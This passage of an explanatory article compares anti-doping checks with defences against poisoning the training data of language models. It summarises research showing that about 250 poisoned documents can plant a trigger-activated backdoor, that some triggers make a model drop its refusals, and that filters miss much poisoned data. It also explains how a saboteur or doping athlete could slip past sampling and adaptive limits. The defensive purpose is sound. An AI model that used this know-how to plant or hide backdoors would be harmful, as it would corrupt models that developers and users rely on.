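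The counterpart for training data is an untouched copy of the original delivery, stored where the people who process the dataset can't change it. If someone disputes a label, the auditor can compare the working version with the untouched copy. The developer can improve on the laboratory here, because comparing two files takes almost no effort and doesn't use them up, so a script can repeat the comparison before each training run.

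### Limits that adapt to one person

The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, follows markers in an athlete's blood and urine over several years. It can detect the effects of doping without finding the drug. Its software starts with limits based on other athletes and adjusts them to the individual with each result. Experts who don't know the athlete's name then judge whether an unusual result points to doping or has another explanation, such as illness or time at high altitude.

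A simplified version of the calculation treats the athlete's usual level as unknown. Let $m_0$ be the average level among athletes, $\tau$ the standard deviation between athletes and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one athlete's results. After $n$ results with an average of $\bar{x}$, Bayes' rule gives the expected level $m_n$ and its remaining uncertainty $v_n$:

$$v_n = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad m_n = v_n\left(\frac{m_0}{\tau^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

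The limits that should contain 99 per cent of the next results are

$$m_n \pm 2.58\sqrt{\sigma^2 + v_n}$$

The table uses invented but plausible figures for haemoglobin in grams per litre, with $m_0 = 150$, $\tau = 8$ and $\sigma = 5$. This athlete's results average 142.

| Earlier results | Expected level | Limits for the next result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 126 to 174 |
| 1 | 144 | 127 to 161 |
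| 5 | 143 | 129 to 157 |
| 20 | 142 | 129 to 155 |

The passport accepts a haemoglobin of 160 on a first test but flags it after five ordinary results. By then it allows a difference of only 14 from the expected level, while a delta check at the same strictness would allow a change of 18 from the previous result. The passport's limit is tighter because an average of several results is more reliable than a single one.

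The calculation also shows two ways a doping athlete can avoid detection. If doping raises this athlete's usual level from 142 to 152, most results will still be inside the limits. If the athlete dopes from the start, so that the first five results average 158, the limits become 143 to 171. The next doped result will then look normal, and an undoped result of 142 would be flagged.

For training data, an auditor could set such limits for each annotator, for example on how often their labels disagree with other people's. New annotators would start with the average for the whole group. This should reveal a sudden change, such as someone selling an established account to a stranger. It would miss an annotator who was dishonest from the first day, as well as rare sabotage. Twenty poisoned labels among 5,000 would change an annotator's rate of disagreement by at most 0.4 percentage points.

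### About 250 documents

Whether reading a sample is a useful defence depends on how many poisoned records a saboteur needs. Researchers used to express that number as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because poisoning them would take far more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea.

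The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double the usual amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict, with and without the phrase on 300 test prompts. They counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. The 250 documents were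 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These experiments covered only simple behaviours. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also left open whether the effects of poisoning during initial training would survive later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that they can in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

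For an auditor who reads random samples, a constant number is bad news. If a dataset of $N$ records contains $k$ poisoned ones, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset held 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor would have to read almost 1.9 million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For the smallest model, about 86,000 would be enough. An auditor has to read more documents as the dataset grows, even though the saboteur's work stays the same.

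Sampling is more practical for preference data. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 250 poisoned pairs would be one in 643, and a sample of about 1,900 would probably include at least one. But readers who recognise only one poisoned pair in ten would need to read ten times as many for the same chance of finding one. These experiments also didn't test preference labels, so the number of poisoned pairs an attack needs may not be 250.

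An automatic check can cover every record, but nearly all its flags would be false alarms, as the earlier table for 250 wrong records in a million showed. It also has to find most of the poisoned records. If a filter removes 90 per cent of them, a saboteur who can insert 2,500 will still have 250 left.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters flagged less than 6 per cent of one kind of poisoned data, even when they were given a full description of the attack. The same types of filter caught every poisoned record in an older dataset where the poison contained a conspicuous made-up word. Filtering is still worth doing because it stops careless saboteurs and forces others to work harder, but a dataset that has passed a filter may still contain poison.

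### Defences that don't need a record to look odd

**Vetted sources.** A developer can control who contributes data instead of judging what they contribute. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their text into the training data at all, and less by how many documents they need. If so, restricting access should be more effective than searching for poisoned documents afterwards.

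Even a reputable source can be unsafe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public training dataset that includes it. That is far more than 250 documents. They also note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this risk less. The forged driving licences suggest that a labelling company should check an annotator's identity document with its issuer, since looking at the document proves little.

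**Limits on one contributor.** A developer can also cap how much data any one person or website supplies. The results of Souly and colleagues imply that the cap should be a number of records rather than a percentage, because 1 per cent of the largest dataset in their experiment would be 1.5 million documents. With a cap of 50 records, a saboteur who needs 250 has to control five accounts, so the cap works only if identity checks make it hard for one person to open that many.

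The right cap is unknown. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model respond negatively to chosen phrases. For the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied, its share of the dataset mattered more than the number of poisoned records, so a developer may need to limit both. None of these experiments tested a cap as a defence.

A developer can test a data source by training one model on all the data and another without that source. Any difference in the models' behaviour may come from the source. This doesn't require anyone to find a suspicious record. Training a second model takes a lot of compute if the model is large, but it is realistic for reward models, which can be much smaller.

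Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of poisoned examples can depend on the other data in the mixture. Some examples had little effect alone but a strong one alongside clean data. Training a model only on the suspect source could therefore make that source look harmless, so the auditor should instead compare models trained on the full mixture with and without it. A bad behaviour could also disappear because the auditor removed clean data that the poison needed. The comparison shows which sources the behaviour depends on, but someone still has to find out which of them is malicious.

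A hidden trigger is another difficulty because the two models may behave identically until it appears. One solution, which seems to be untested, is to keep comparing models after training. Suppose five companies supply labels and the developer trains five reward models, each without one company's data. If one company poisoned its labels, the four models trained on them should react to the trigger, while the fifth should not. The models would then disagree whenever they all scored a pair containing the trigger, even if nobody knew what to look for. Honest differences between the companies' labels would cause false alarms, and the method could miss the trigger if two companies had poisoned their labels in the same way.

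**Testing the trained model.** The last option is to look for the effects of poison in the model's behaviour. Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model is clean, because a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally when the trigger is absent. In the fine-tuning experiments, poisoned and unpoisoned models had similar scores on standard benchmarks.

Tests designed to find hidden behaviour have had mixed results. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every case, compared with 30 per cent of cases for an unpoisoned model. An automated audit, in which one AI model questions another at length, barely distinguished poisoned from unpoisoned models. Direct questioning worked much less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Its 30 per cent false-alarm rate would also be a problem in practice,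 because a developer can't withdraw nearly a third of its sound models.

More training on clean data may weaken the poison even if no one has found it. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training them on clean text. The models switched less often over time, but the rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The researchers compared only three cases and drew no general rule.

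The defender has one advantage, as Anthropic also points out, which is being able to decide how to examine the data and the model after the attacker has chosen which records to poison. Anti-doping organisations use this advantage by storing samples for up to ten years and retesting them with newer methods. A developer can likewise keep old datasets and recheck them with better methods, and can avoid publishing the exact checks in use.

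To find out how well all these defences work together, a developer could copy the undercover test of the collection sites. A separate team would try to get a harmless trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model mention a certain colour, into a test copy of the dataset without telling the auditors when or how. Unlike randomly planted errors, these records would come from people trying to get past the checks. If the team succeeds, the developer has found a weakness, but even if it fails, a more skilled or better-informed saboteur might still succeed.
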